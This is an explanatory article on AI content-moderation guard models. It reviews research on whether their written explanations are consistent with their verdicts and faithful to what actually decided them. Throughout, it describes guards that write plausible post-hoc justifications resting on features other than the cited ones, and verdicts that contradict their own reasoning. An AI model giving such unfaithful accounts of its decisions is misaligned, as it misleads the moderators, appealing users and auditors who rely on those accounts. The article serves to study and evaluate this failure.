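# Faithfulness and usefulness of the explanations given by AI content moderation models

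## What does a reasoning guard write, and when is its explanation faithful?

A guard model is a language model that decides whether a piece of text breaks a safety policy. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a post on a forum or marketplace. Early guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard (2023), returned little more than a label, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category code. Since early 2025, a growing number of guard models, called reasoning guards, also write an explanation of the label, ranging from one sentence to several paragraphs.

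Developers of reasoning guards usually present the explanation as a gain in transparency. That depends on whether the explanation reflects the actual basis for the decision and whether it helps the moderators, users and auditors who read it. Even a guard that makes accurate decisions can give explanations that are both unfaithful and unhelpful.

### Policy and content in, verdict and explanation out

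*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard as a function f(x | G) = (y, c, e), where x is the content, G the policy, y the verdict, c the list of policy categories that the content violates (empty if the verdict is "safe"), and e the explanation. The paper's guard also accepts images, video and sound, but the form is the same for text.

A guard can learn its policy in training or receive it in the request. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guards from Alibaba with a built-in list of 28 risk categories. Each request gives only the categories' names and short codes ("ti" for threats and intimidation, "sec" for safe), and the model relies on criteria it learned in training. The larger YuFeng-XGuard model also lets the operator write rules into the request, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for this. A reader can check an explanation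 against a written rule, but not against a criterion stored only in the model's weights.

Take an invented case. A neighbourhood forum runs a guard with one rule in the request:

> Threats. Remove a post that states an intention to injure a person or an animal. Keep jokes and exaggeration that an ordinary reader would not take as a plan.

A member posts:

> Week three of next door's dog howling until 2 a.m. One more damn night and I'm putting something in its bowl.

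The guard returns:

> Verdict: unsafe
>
> Category: Threats
>
> Explanation: The author says that if there is "one more damn night", they are "putting something in its bowl". An ordinary reader would take this to mean poisoning or drugging the neighbour's dog, which is an intention to injure an animal. Nothing in the post marks it as a joke. The rule on threats applies.

The post is borderline, and two careful moderators could well disagree about it. "Something" could mean rat poison, a sleeping pill or a bone, and people short of sleep exaggerate. The explanation still sounds sensible, and most readers would accept it.

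### Three orders of output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so only text written before the verdict can influence it.

Some guards write the explanation before the verdict. GuardReasoner is the best-known example, and Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained a series of such guards at NVIDIA. Their training texts came from a larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, which was given the policy, the conversation and the correct label, and told to reason about why that label was right. The researchers read 100 of these texts, found that some mentioned the supplied label, and built filters to catch and regenerate them. The guard therefore learns to write what looks like deliberation from examples written by a model that had been given the answer. The guard's own reasoning could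 still be faithful, since it has no label when it judges a new post, but nothing in the training rewarded an accurate report of how it reached a decision.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested how much written reasoning a guard needs to reach an accurate verdict. They measured accuracy by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that were flagged). On standard safety benchmarks, their guard averaged 0.841 with full reasoning of about 300 tokens, 0.841 with a single sentence of about 15 tokens, and 0.832 with no reasoning. On benchmarks with unfamiliar policies written into the request, the scores were 0.878, 0.854 and 0.845. Nearly all of the reasoning is therefore unnecessary for accuracy under a familiar policy, but some of it seems to improve accuracy under a new one.

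*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. It fine-tunes an existing guard, Llama Guard 3, on two-round conversations in which the model gives its verdict and categories first and its explanation second. An operator who needs only the verdict can stop after the first round to save time. The explanation is post-hoc by design, because the model writes it after giving the verdict. Here too, the training explanations came from larger models that already had the correct label. This can lead to explanations that strain to justify the label, as in one of the larger models' samples in the paper. A user had asked how to ride the subway without paying, and the label was "violence, aiding_and_abetting, incitement". The explanation takes the label as given and tries to make "violence" fit, eventually saying that fare evasion "can sometimes lead to confrontations".

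YuFeng-XGuard goes further by making the category code its first token. The probability the model gives that code serves as a confidence score. Forum software could remove the dog post based on that token alone. If someone wants the explanation, the model continues writing.

Verdict-first designs are attractive because they are fast and appear to lose little accuracy. Wen and colleagues trained models in both orders on 15,000 examples and got 81.2% accuracy with the verdict first and 78.1% with the explanation first, although with 9,000 examples the explanation-first version had a slightly better F1 score. Lin and colleagues compared the orders on eight groups of benchmarks. After ordinary training, the explanation-first order scored lower on all eight, by 0.15 to 2.3 points, and they concluded that the model's written reasoning may even distract from accurate judgement. When they added reinforcement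 learning, a further training stage that rewards good outputs, explanation-first scored higher on six of the eight. The rewards covered the verdict, the category and the output format, but not the content of the explanation. The released model skips this stage and gives its verdict first.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe their explanations as exposing the model's internal reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call theirs an "explicit intermediate representation of the model's decision process", although it comes last in the output. Lin and colleagues argue that a model that learns verdict and explanation together will drift towards verdicts it can coherently justify. That may be so, but a general effect of training doesn't guarantee that the justification given for the dog post is what decided the verdict on it. An explanation written after the verdict can still be accurate, just as a person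 who flinches at a photograph may afterwards say correctly what in it made them flinch.

In the newest designs, the guard reasons in a form that people can't read. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with hidden states, the arrays of numbers a model computes internally, and feeds each state back in as the next input in place of a word. These designs are meant to make guards faster. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its teacher model, which writes an explanation first, took over nine seconds to decide on a single input, while LR-GUARD, the successor with hidden reasoning, took about 0.07 seconds.

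A guard of this kind needs another component to produce an explanation. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes the hidden states and the text to a separate small model. LR-GUARD uses one underlying model with two sets of add-on weights. The first set reaches the verdict and outputs evidence phrases, the words in the content listed as the reason for the verdict (for the dog post, presumably "putting something in its bowl"). The second set runs only on request. It takes the hidden states and writes a case for the harmless reading, a case for the harmful reading and a comparison of the two. This text has no effect on the verdict.

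Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden states matter by replacing them with states from another input of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. States from an input with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the right answer, and states from an input with the same label raised it on average. This is decent evidence that the verdict depends on the states, but it doesn't show whether the reconstructed text describes them. The second set of weights learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, and the researchers scored its output by similarity to that reasoning (0.83 to 0.89 out of 1). But LR-GUARD and its teacher get different F1 scores on every benchmark, so they do not always reach the same verdict. When they disagree, a good copy of the teacher's reasoning is a poor account of LR-GUARD's. Islam and colleagues note, citing earlier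 work on language models, that readable reasoning may not reflect the actual decision process.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People call an explanation "good" for several unrelated reasons. The table lists five of them, along with what each one compares and what someone would need to check it.

| Property | What it compares | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | The verdict with the one the policy's owner would give | A trusted label |
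| Consistency | The explanation's conclusion with the verdict given beside it | The guard's output alone |
| Policy grounding | The explanation with the rule and with the content | The output, the content and a written rule |
| Faithfulness | The explanation with what the verdict depended on | The guard itself, to run again on altered content |
| Usefulness | A reader's decisions with the explanation and without it | People doing their actual task |

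Suppose the forum's owner agrees that the dog post is a threat, so the verdict is correct. Someone then runs the guard on two edited copies. With "damn" deleted, the verdict changes to "safe". With "damn" left in and the ending changed to "I'm ringing the council", the verdict stays "unsafe". The verdict depended on the swear word and not on the act that the explanation cites, so the explanation is unfaithful. It is still plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, because it agrees with the verdict and applies the forum's rule sensibly.

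If the guard instead keeps its verdict when "damn" is deleted and changes it when the bowl is removed, the same explanation is faithful, at least as far as two edits can show. Two edits are limited evidence, because a verdict may depend on several features jointly, and deleting a swear word changes a post's tone as well as its vocabulary. Reading the explanation cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the guard's behaviour. A panel of people who rate how convincing explanations are, or a language model that grades them, therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

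An explanation can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. If the owner reads the post as a tired neighbour venting, "unsafe" is a mistake, but an explanation that truthfully points to the bowl shows the moderator which reading to reject. An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded in policy. In the first scenario, "The post contains a swear word near a complaint about a neighbour" would be a faithful explanation, but it applies none of the forum's rules.

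Policy grounding also fails in less obvious ways. Lin and colleagues publish a sample output for an operator's rule against describing non-private parts of the body with more than three adjectives in a suggestive context. The input has "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" tracing the "smooth, elegant curve" of a collarbone. YuFeng-XGuard flags it with a confidence of 0.90. According to its explanation, the text describes the collarbone with four adjectives, but the explanation then lists five, three of which describe the fingers. The verdict may be defensible if the rule allows a count across both body parts, but the explanation does not apply the rule to the actual text.

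A guard's explanation is inconsistent with its verdict if, for example, it concludes that an ordinary reader would take the dog post as venting, but the verdict is still "unsafe". The operator's settings can also cause inconsistency. YuFeng-XGuard counts content as unsafe only if the confidence score reaches a threshold that the operator sets, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for chatbots' responses. If the model assigns a response the code for threats with a confidence of 0.67, the response therefore passes as safe, while the explanation, which continues from the code, argues that it is a threat.

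An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it. "This post is unsafe because it threatens an animal" may be correct, consistent, grounded and faithful, but it adds almost nothing for a moderator who has already seen the category.

### Who reads the explanations

Lin and colleagues name moderation review and auditing as the times to ask their guard for an explanation. Moderators decide single cases, often quickly, and need explanations that help them notice wrong verdicts. A fluent but unfaithful explanation may instead encourage overreliance, where they accept a verdict they should have overruled.

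A member whose post was removed needs to know which rule applied and to which words, in a form they can dispute or act on. In the swear-word scenario, the dog owner's neighbour would rewrite the ending, keep the "damn", and have the post removed again.

Auditors review thousands of decisions to check whether the guard enforces its owner's policy. If the explanations all cite threats to animals but the guard is reacting to swearing, the audit will report an animal cruelty problem on the forum and miss the guard's error. Developers need faithfulness most directly, because they use explanations to find out why a guard fails and what to change in its training. They are also the only readers who can routinely rerun the guard on an edited post.

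## Does the verdict agree with the written reasoning?

Consistency is the easiest of the five properties to check, because it needs only the guard's output. The explanation and the verdict can disagree through under-enforcement, where the explanation describes a violation but the verdict is "safe", or over-enforcement, where the explanation describes no violation but the verdict is "unsafe".

The dog post can show both kinds of mismatch. If the guard writes that "putting something in its bowl" is a threat to poison an animal but returns "safe", the post stays up even though the guard's own text contains the reason to remove it. If the explanation describes the post as venting but the verdict is "unsafe", the forum removes the post, which is over-enforcement. If the forum also forwards that explanation to the member, they can use it to appeal.

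### Counting the disagreements

Say the forum's owner collects 1,000 outputs and sorts each one by what the explanation concludes and what the verdict is.

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation finds harm | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Explanation finds no harm | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The explanation and the verdict disagree in 20 + 30 = 50 of the 1,000 outputs, so the overall disagreement rate is 5%. The under-enforcement rate is the share of harm-finding explanations that end in "safe", which is 20/400, or 5%. The over-enforcement rate is 30/600, also 5%. The three rates match only by coincidence.

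The 50 contradictions give a different rate for each verdict, so a contradiction rate means little unless its denominator is stated. A moderator who reviews only removals sees 410 "unsafe" verdicts, and 30 of them (7.3%) come with an explanation that supports leaving the post up. Among the 590 posts that stay up, 20 (3.4%) come with an explanation that supports removal.

The overall agreement rate is especially misleading when harmful posts are rare. If a guard finds harm in 20 of 1,000 posts in its explanations but always gives the verdict "safe", its explanations and verdicts agree 98% of the time, yet its under-enforcement rate is 100%.

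The table also doesn't show whether the verdict or the explanation's conclusion is right when they disagree. Exactly one of them is, since there are only two possible answers, but finding out which takes a trusted label. Their overall accuracy can't be far apart, because they differ on only 50 outputs. If the verdicts are right 90% of the time, the conclusions are right between 85% and 95% of the time. However, this doesn't limit how often both are wrong together.

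Sorting the explanations into rows is difficult. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity classifiers that write explanations, includes an output in which the explanation finds that a post demeans gay people, adds that this "falls under the definition of hate speech", and then ends by labelling the post "Normal", which is also the verdict. Comparing only the last sentence with the verdict would show agreement, while comparing the whole explanation would show under-enforcement. In another output, the explanation describes irony, but the label is "Threatening". If the policy treats both as violations, the two-by-two table would count this as agreement, although the explanation does not support the category. The study found such cases with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another.

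### ConsisGuard's path from policy to verdict

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Alibaba and Chinese universities, is the most detailed work on this failure in guards. The team calls the failure the deliberation-to-enforcement gap and describes a guard's work as two steps, C → R → Y. C is the policy, which they call a safety constitution and divide into 8 risk dimensions and 25 categories. R is the written reasoning and Y is the verdict. The guard can misapply the policy in its reasoning (C → R) or give a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasoning (R → Y). Under- and over-enforcement are failures in the second step.

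A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, scores both steps on a ten-point scale. The grounding score, S_pg, rates whether the reasoning picks out the relevant rule and applies it correctly to the content. The entailment score, S_de, rates whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The combined score is a weighted average:

S_pec = λ·S_pg + (1 − λ)·S_de

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much grounding counts. The researchers label an output as an enforcement gap based only on whether S_de falls below a threshold they chose on validation data.

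As motivation, they grouped outputs by combined score and found that the groups with lower scores also had lower F1. An ambiguous post could easily produce both muddled reasoning and a wrong verdict, so this pattern would probably appear even if neither caused the other. It therefore doesn't show that contradictions cause wrong verdicts.

One of the two parts of ConsisGuard's training is filtering the data. As in the work of Sreedhar and colleagues, the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, is given the correct verdict before it writes its reasoning. The judge then scores each example, and the researchers discard those with a combined score below a threshold. Two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, are trained on the rest. Barring mistakes by the judge, few of these examples contain reasoning that contradicts the verdict.

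Wang and colleagues suspected that this would not be enough, because a model might learn to write sensible reasoning and still reach its verdict by a partly separate route. The other part of the training therefore works on the model's internals, specifically its attention heads. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and a model has hundreds of them. The researchers used causal tracing, a family of methods that intervene on individual components and measure how the output changes, to find one set of heads that matters for writing the reasoning and another that matters for the verdict. For each set they added up the heads' average activations, which gave two vectors, v_R for reasoning and v_Y for the verdict. They also computed both vectors on highly consistent examples and kept those fixed as targets, v_R* and v_Y*. Training then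 adds this penalty:

L_fc = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η·‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its target. The last term, weighted by η, grows if the vectors drift apart but stays at zero if they drift by the same amount in the same direction. A further penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen reference copy, so that the alignment doesn't damage what the model has already learned.

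The penalty may not prevent every contradiction, because the vectors are averages. A model could match the average pattern of a consistent guard and still contradict itself on a particular post.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues tested the guards on five benchmarks of user prompts and five of chatbot responses, then removed each part of the training in turn. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with F1 in percent.

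| Version | F1, prompts | F1, responses | S_pec, prompts | S_pec, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered reasoning | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the head alignment | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from the filtered reasoning. Adding the head alignment raises F1 by another 0.48 points on prompts and 0.87 on responses, and the consistency score by about 0.3. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it raises F1 by 0.37 points on prompts and 0.68 on responses, and consistency by about 0.6 points.

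The results for the smaller model also show that a more consistent version can be less accurate. On prompts, the version without the filtered reasoning scores 8.53 for consistency and 74.09 for F1, while the version without the head alignment scores lower on consistency, at 8.20, but much higher on F1, at 80.59.

The filter uses two scores, and the researchers tested it with each one removed. Without the grounding score, which measures whether a training example applies the policy correctly, the larger model's F1 fell from 81.58 to 79.90 on prompts and from 81.65 to 80.09 on responses. Without the entailment score, which measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, F1 fell less, to 80.88 and 80.98. The grounding score therefore mattered more for accuracy, perhaps because the teacher already had the correct verdict and seldom argued against it.

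Two further comparisons support the head alignment. Wang and colleagues trained the models on equal amounts of data, to check that ConsisGuard's advantage did not come from having more examples, and ConsisGuard still had the best F1. Aligning randomly chosen heads helped little, and aligning the model's final layer helped more, but less than aligning the traced heads.

The improvement over other guards is small. The larger ConsisGuard averages 81.58 on prompts and 81.65 on responses, while the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which Wang and colleagues did not train for consistency, averages 80.82 and 81.22. Differences of less than a point could plausibly come from randomness in training.

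The paper charts this gap as under- and over-enforcement. A model trained on unfiltered reasoning shows both, filtering the reasoning reduces them, and the full method reduces them further. The text reports this order but no rates, so we can't use the study to fill in the owner's two-by-two table.

### Problems with the consistency score

Wang and colleagues use the same kind of score from a judge model to pick the training examples and to grade the finished model. A guard model trained on examples the judge scored highly will tend to write text that also scores highly, whether or not a person would find it more consistent. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that validation by people and by several judge models would strengthen the results. They also advise reading the scores together with F1.

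The entailment score also measures more than entailment. Under its instructions, the judge should give 1 to 3 points when the reasoning and verdict reach opposite conclusions, which tests consistency. But it should also deduct two points for each type of harm the reasoning misses, three points for calling something harmful because of a single neutral word, and further points for overlooking context. These deductions penalize misreading the content. If the guard explains that the word "damn" in the dog post is abusive and returns "unsafe", the verdict follows from the reasoning, but the guard would still lose points.

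Averaging can hide the most important cases, in which the verdict contradicts the reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not state which λ they used, but if it was 0.5, a guard that explains the dog post well and then returns "safe" might get 8 for grounding and 2 for entailment, which combine to 5. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contradict themselves and score 5, while the other 950 average 9.62, the overall average is 9.39, the same as the larger ConsisGuard's score on prompts. A guard with no contradictions could have the same average.

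The paper also reports different scores for the same model in different comparisons. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 8.02 on prompts in the comparison above but 8.39 in another, with the same F1 of 69.94. On responses, the two scores are 8.42 and 8.50. The judge may have graded the outputs twice, or the researchers may have generated them again. The 0.37-point difference on prompts is larger than the 0.28 points that the head alignment adds there.

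The most consistent guard in the study is not the most accurate, which is the most awkward result for the paper's argument. That guard was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses pairs of outputs and teaches a model to make the better one more likely. The DPO version of the larger guard scores 9.65 for consistency on prompts and 9.71 on responses, against 9.36 and 9.42 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 is lower, at 80.69 and 80.88 against 81.58 and 81.65. Wang and colleagues reply that preference training improves consistency on the surface and does less to reduce the discrepancy between the internal vectors. That may be right, but ConsisGuard was likely to do well on this measure because its training penalises the discrepancy directly.

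The DPO result matters in practice because a contradiction between the verdict and the reasoning is a sign that something has gone wrong, and an operator can send such cases to a moderator without labels. If training removes contradictions faster than errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will come with explanations that support the wrong verdict.

### Contradiction rates elsewhere

Few papers report contradiction rates for guard models. *SMARTER* and *ConsisGuard* show that contradictions happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. The closest measurement with usable counts comes from software engineering. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models a written requirement and a short Python function and asked for a "yes" or "no" answer on whether the function met the requirement. The requirement corresponds to the moderation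 policy, and the function to the content being moderated. Rejecting a function while explaining that it is fine corresponds to over-enforcement, and accepting a function while describing its faults corresponds to under-enforcement.

The test set had over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy function. One prompt asked only for an answer, another for an answer and a short explanation, and a third for an answer, an explanation and a repaired function. For the two prompts that ask for reasons, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o label each explanation as consistent with the answer, contradictory or unclear, and told it to ignore whether the code was correct. This is a cleaner test than ConsisGuard's entailment score, because the quality of the reasoning is not supposed to affect the label.

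GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, Llama 3.1 98 times, Gemini 2.0 Flash 147 times and Mistral Small 158 times. Jin and Chen report counts rather than rates. If the counts cover both prompts and all the tasks, each model produced somewhat over 2,800 outputs, and the rates range from about 2% for GPT-4o to a little over 5% for Mistral Small. The true rates are probably higher, because the fullest prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no", so fewer outputs contained an explanation to check. GPT-4o's count may also be too low because it graded its own outputs, and Jin and Chen cite evidence that models favour text they have written.

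Models contradict their explanations in different directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the function although its explanation was favourable. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted the function although its explanation pointed to defects. Llama and Mistral also mostly accepted functions they had criticised, in 73% and 72% of their contradictions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more evenly split. If guards vary in the same way, two could have the same overall contradiction rate even though one lets through threats it has recognised and the other removes posts it has cleared.

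Asking for more text did not reliably make the explanations more consistent. When the prompt also required a repaired function, GPT-4o's contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 24 to 39 over the three benchmarks, while Gemini's fell from 185 to 128. The extra requirements also changed the answers: on one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct functions when asked only for a "yes" or "no", and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair. GPT-4o still had the fewest inconsistent explanations of the five models. It was mostly wrong about correct code, but its explanations mostly agreed with its wrong answers.

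*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates of disagreement in general reasoning models. In the two smallest models tested, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters, the final answer differed from the answer reached in the reasoning in over 30% of outputs. The study counted only outputs from cases in which the model had already changed its answer in response to a planted hint or an altered setting, so the rate on ordinary questions may be far lower. Size seems to matter for guards as well, since the base model with 3 billion parameters scored lower on consistency in the ConsisGuard study than the one with 7 billion (7.45 against 8.02 on prompts).

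### Why perfect agreement does not show faithfulness

Suppose the forum's owner is choosing between two guards. Guard A bases its verdict on what the author intends. Guard B, as in the swear-word scenario, bases its verdict on a swear word and then writes the most convincing explanation for that verdict. In the two-by-two table, every output from both guards falls in the two cells where explanation and verdict agree. Both guards therefore score 100%, even though all of Guard B's explanations are unfaithful.

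Only editing the posts would distinguish the two guards. Guard B is plausible. A verdict-first guard like the one Wen and colleagues trained learns from explanations that all justify the verdict before them, so its training teaches it to be highly consistent.

If a guard's explanation concludes that a post is a threat but its verdict is "safe", the explanation cannot be a full account of how the guard reached that verdict. Something else determined the verdict, such as a separate process inside the model or a confidence threshold in the forum's settings. Contradictions are therefore evidence against faithfulness, though their absence doesn't establish it.

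Agreement between the explanation and the verdict also doesn't show that the verdict is right. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team of guards for images with text, uses terms that sound like ConsisGuard's but measure something else. It defines over-flagging as a "harmful" verdict, with an explanation that names a harm, on content that human annotators marked as benign. Under-flagging is a "benign" verdict, with an explanation that finds no harm, on content the annotators marked as harmful. In both cases the explanation agrees with a verdict that the annotators reject, so a guard can score perfectly on entailment no matter how often it over-flags. The study found over-flagging to be the more common of the two errors.

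Human labels can also be wrong. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for explanations of hate speech verdicts, discusses a case in which a model's verdict differs from the dataset's label, but its explanation gives good reasons to think the label is wrong. When a verdict looks wrong but its explanation is consistent, the owner should sometimes recheck the label.

A correct verdict can also come with an explanation that agrees with it but gets the cause wrong. Jin and Chen examined buggy functions that the models had correctly rejected and whose bugs were known. GPT-4o's explanations correctly described the symptom, such as a wrong result, in 95% to 100% of cases, but identified the kind of bug in only 58% to 71%, depending on the benchmark. A developer who trusted the explanation could repair the wrong part of the code.

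Explanations of wrong verdicts tend to read as smoothly as explanations of correct ones. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations of hate speech verdicts on a five-point scale. Explanations that justified an incorrect classification got lower marks for content, but their fluency could remain acceptable. Careful raters notice some of these errors, but not from the quality of the writing.

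*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) comes closest to finding a model like Guard B. The researchers collected harmless comments that language models had flagged as toxic and asked the same models to explain why. The models responded with stock safety language that supported the verdict and rarely mentioned the people or situations in the comment that might have triggered the flag. The researchers then stopped asking the models and used indirect methods instead.

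Experiments can test whether the reasoning produces the verdict by changing the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that the verdict is settled before the reasoning begins. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a reasoning guard rewrite its reasoning from scratch, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. That could happen either because the guard reasons soundly and reaches the same conclusion each time, or because it fits new reasoning to a verdict it has already reached.

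## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict, or justify it afterwards?

A guard that writes four sentences about the dog post and then returns "unsafe" may have reached the verdict through those sentences. It may also have settled on "unsafe" by the time it had processed the post and written the sentences only to justify that decision, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. The text could be identical in both cases, but the difference matters to a developer trying to fix a wrong verdict. The mistake is somewhere in the sentences if they produced the verdict, but if they didn't, the developer could correct every one of them and still get the same verdict on the next post.

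### Learning to argue for a known answer

Like the guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained, GuardReasoner learned from reasoning by a model that already had the correct answer. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from four public datasets in which annotators had labelled conversations with chatbots as harmful or harmless, mostly without giving reasons. They gave GPT-4o each user's prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and told it to write the steps in between, keeping each step as small as possible and the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. This produced 127,544 examples with between three and four steps each.

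The researchers then trained three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first stage, the guard learns to reproduce the reasoning R and the verdict Y for each piece of content X. Training raises the probability of both together, which splits into two parts:

log P(R, Y | X) = log P(R | X) + log P(Y | X, R)

The part log P(R | X) rewards the guard for predicting every word of GPT-4o's reasoning, from the first. GPT-4o already had the label when it wrote that reasoning, so its opening sentences probably lean towards the label. A guard can imitate such openings well only if it has a good guess at the verdict before it writes anything. The part log P(Y | X, R) rewards the guard for giving the verdict that the reasoning supports, because the two almost always match in the examples. A guard trained this way could therefore settle on a verdict early, write reasoning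 that fits it, and then copy the verdict from the reasoning. This is a prediction based on the training objective, not a measurement.

GPT-4o would have written a competent explanation of the dog post for either label. It would have said that "something in its bowl" means poison if the annotator had labelled the post harmful, and that tired people exaggerate if the annotator had labelled it harmless. The guard would learn from whichever explanation matched the label, but neither shows how to work out the label from the post.

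The guard may still learn a usable method, and not only how to justify a verdict, from examples where the label is right and GPT-4o finds the actual reason for it. Students learn from worked solutions whose writers knew the answer, and many go on to solve new problems.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization on hard examples. Liu and colleagues had the guard write several outputs for each training input and kept the inputs that led to both correct and wrong verdicts. They added outputs from guards trained on other subsets of the data, for variety. Then they trained the guard to prefer a randomly chosen output with the correct verdict to a randomly chosen one with the wrong verdict, and gave somewhat more weight to inputs with many wrong outputs.

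"Correct" here refers only to the verdict. If one output flags the dog post because of the bowl and another because of the swear word, both count as correct, and training may favor either. This stage also trains the guard to give the same verdict on every attempt.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanations by asking whether people agreed with the guard model's verdict after reading its reasoning. They call this a crude proxy for explainability and say they did not fully explore how well the reasoning matches the final prediction.

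Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to showing the teacher model the label because this encourages reasoning that "supports a predetermined decision". Their guard, ARBITER, instead learns from reasoning that its own base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, wrote without the label. The base model wrote the strongest cases for a harmless reading and a harmful one separately, then compared them. ARBITER later served as the teacher for LR-GUARD.

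However, the researchers later added the correct verdict, taken from the label, after each comparison, whichever side the comparison had favoured. An extra training term also pulls the guard's internal representation of the comparison towards the case that matches the label. Unless the researchers filtered out examples in which the base model had favoured the wrong side, those examples would teach the guard to give verdicts that don't follow from its reasoning.

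### The same model with and without reasoning

If the reasoning produces the verdict, a guard model should presumably do worse without it. Dongbin Na tested this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by training two versions of a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters on GuardReasoner's data. One learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict, with everything else the same. On 13 public benchmarks, averaged over three training runs, the F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.4, so the two versions performed about equally well.

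Other comparisons came out differently. The table gives F1 in percent, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Na, Llama with 1.2 billion parameters | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| Na, T5 with 220 million parameters | 80.02 | 72.97 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama with 8 billion parameters | 67.48 | 83.34 |
| ARBITER's base model on ToxicChat, ordinary training loss | 81.25 | 70.80 |
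| ARBITER's base model on ToxicChat, weighted training loss | 81.25 | 82.16 |

Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, because a known weakness in how such models learn to generate text could explain the drop.

The gap of nearly 16 points in GuardReasoner's own comparison probably comes from a weak baseline, the model trained without reasoning. Most of the gap came from detecting whether a chatbot had refused a request, where that model scored 56.57. The same model trained on labels from one of the four datasets scored 87.65 on that task, so something went wrong when the researchers combined the datasets. On harmful responses, the version with reasoning led by only 0.28 points. Na's much smaller model without reasoning, trained on the same four sources, averaged 81.42.

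The ARBITER results depend on how training weights the parts of the output. An ordinary loss averages over all the words, so the single word that gives the verdict has little influence when the reasoning is long. With that loss, two-sided reasoning lowered F1 by over 10 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts. When Islam and colleagues averaged the loss separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts, two-sided reasoning raised F1 by about 1 point. The comparison includes no model trained with the weighted loss but without reasoning, so the gain could come from either change. On benchmarks that the guards had not trained on, the difference ranged from a drop of 3 points to a gain of 6.

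Overall, reasoning seems to add little accuracy on standard benchmarks. This is only limited evidence that the reasoning is post-hoc, because each comparison involves two different models. Results from the guard without reasoning show that a model can reach these verdicts without writing anything down, but not how a guard that does write reasoning reaches them.

The result is also narrow, because the controlled evidence comes only from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Na's conclusion mentions models with 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, but at 3 billion Na only compared the published GuardReasoner with a smaller model of a different design. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help where a policy has several interlocking rules. That would fit the finding by Sreedhar and colleagues that reasoning helped most with unfamiliar policies.

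### Why a stable verdict doesn't settle the question

Na also studied a single guard. The study assumes that the guard has a verdict it would give from the content alone, and then writes reasoning to fit it. To test this, Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same input and compared the verdicts. The majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs.

Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 posts, and its verdicts before reasoning are wrong on 180 of them. If reasoning changes 5.08% of the verdicts, it changes about 51. Even if every change corrects an error, about 129 errors remain. If the changes are random, about 9 correct an error and about 42 turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the number of errors rises to about 213.

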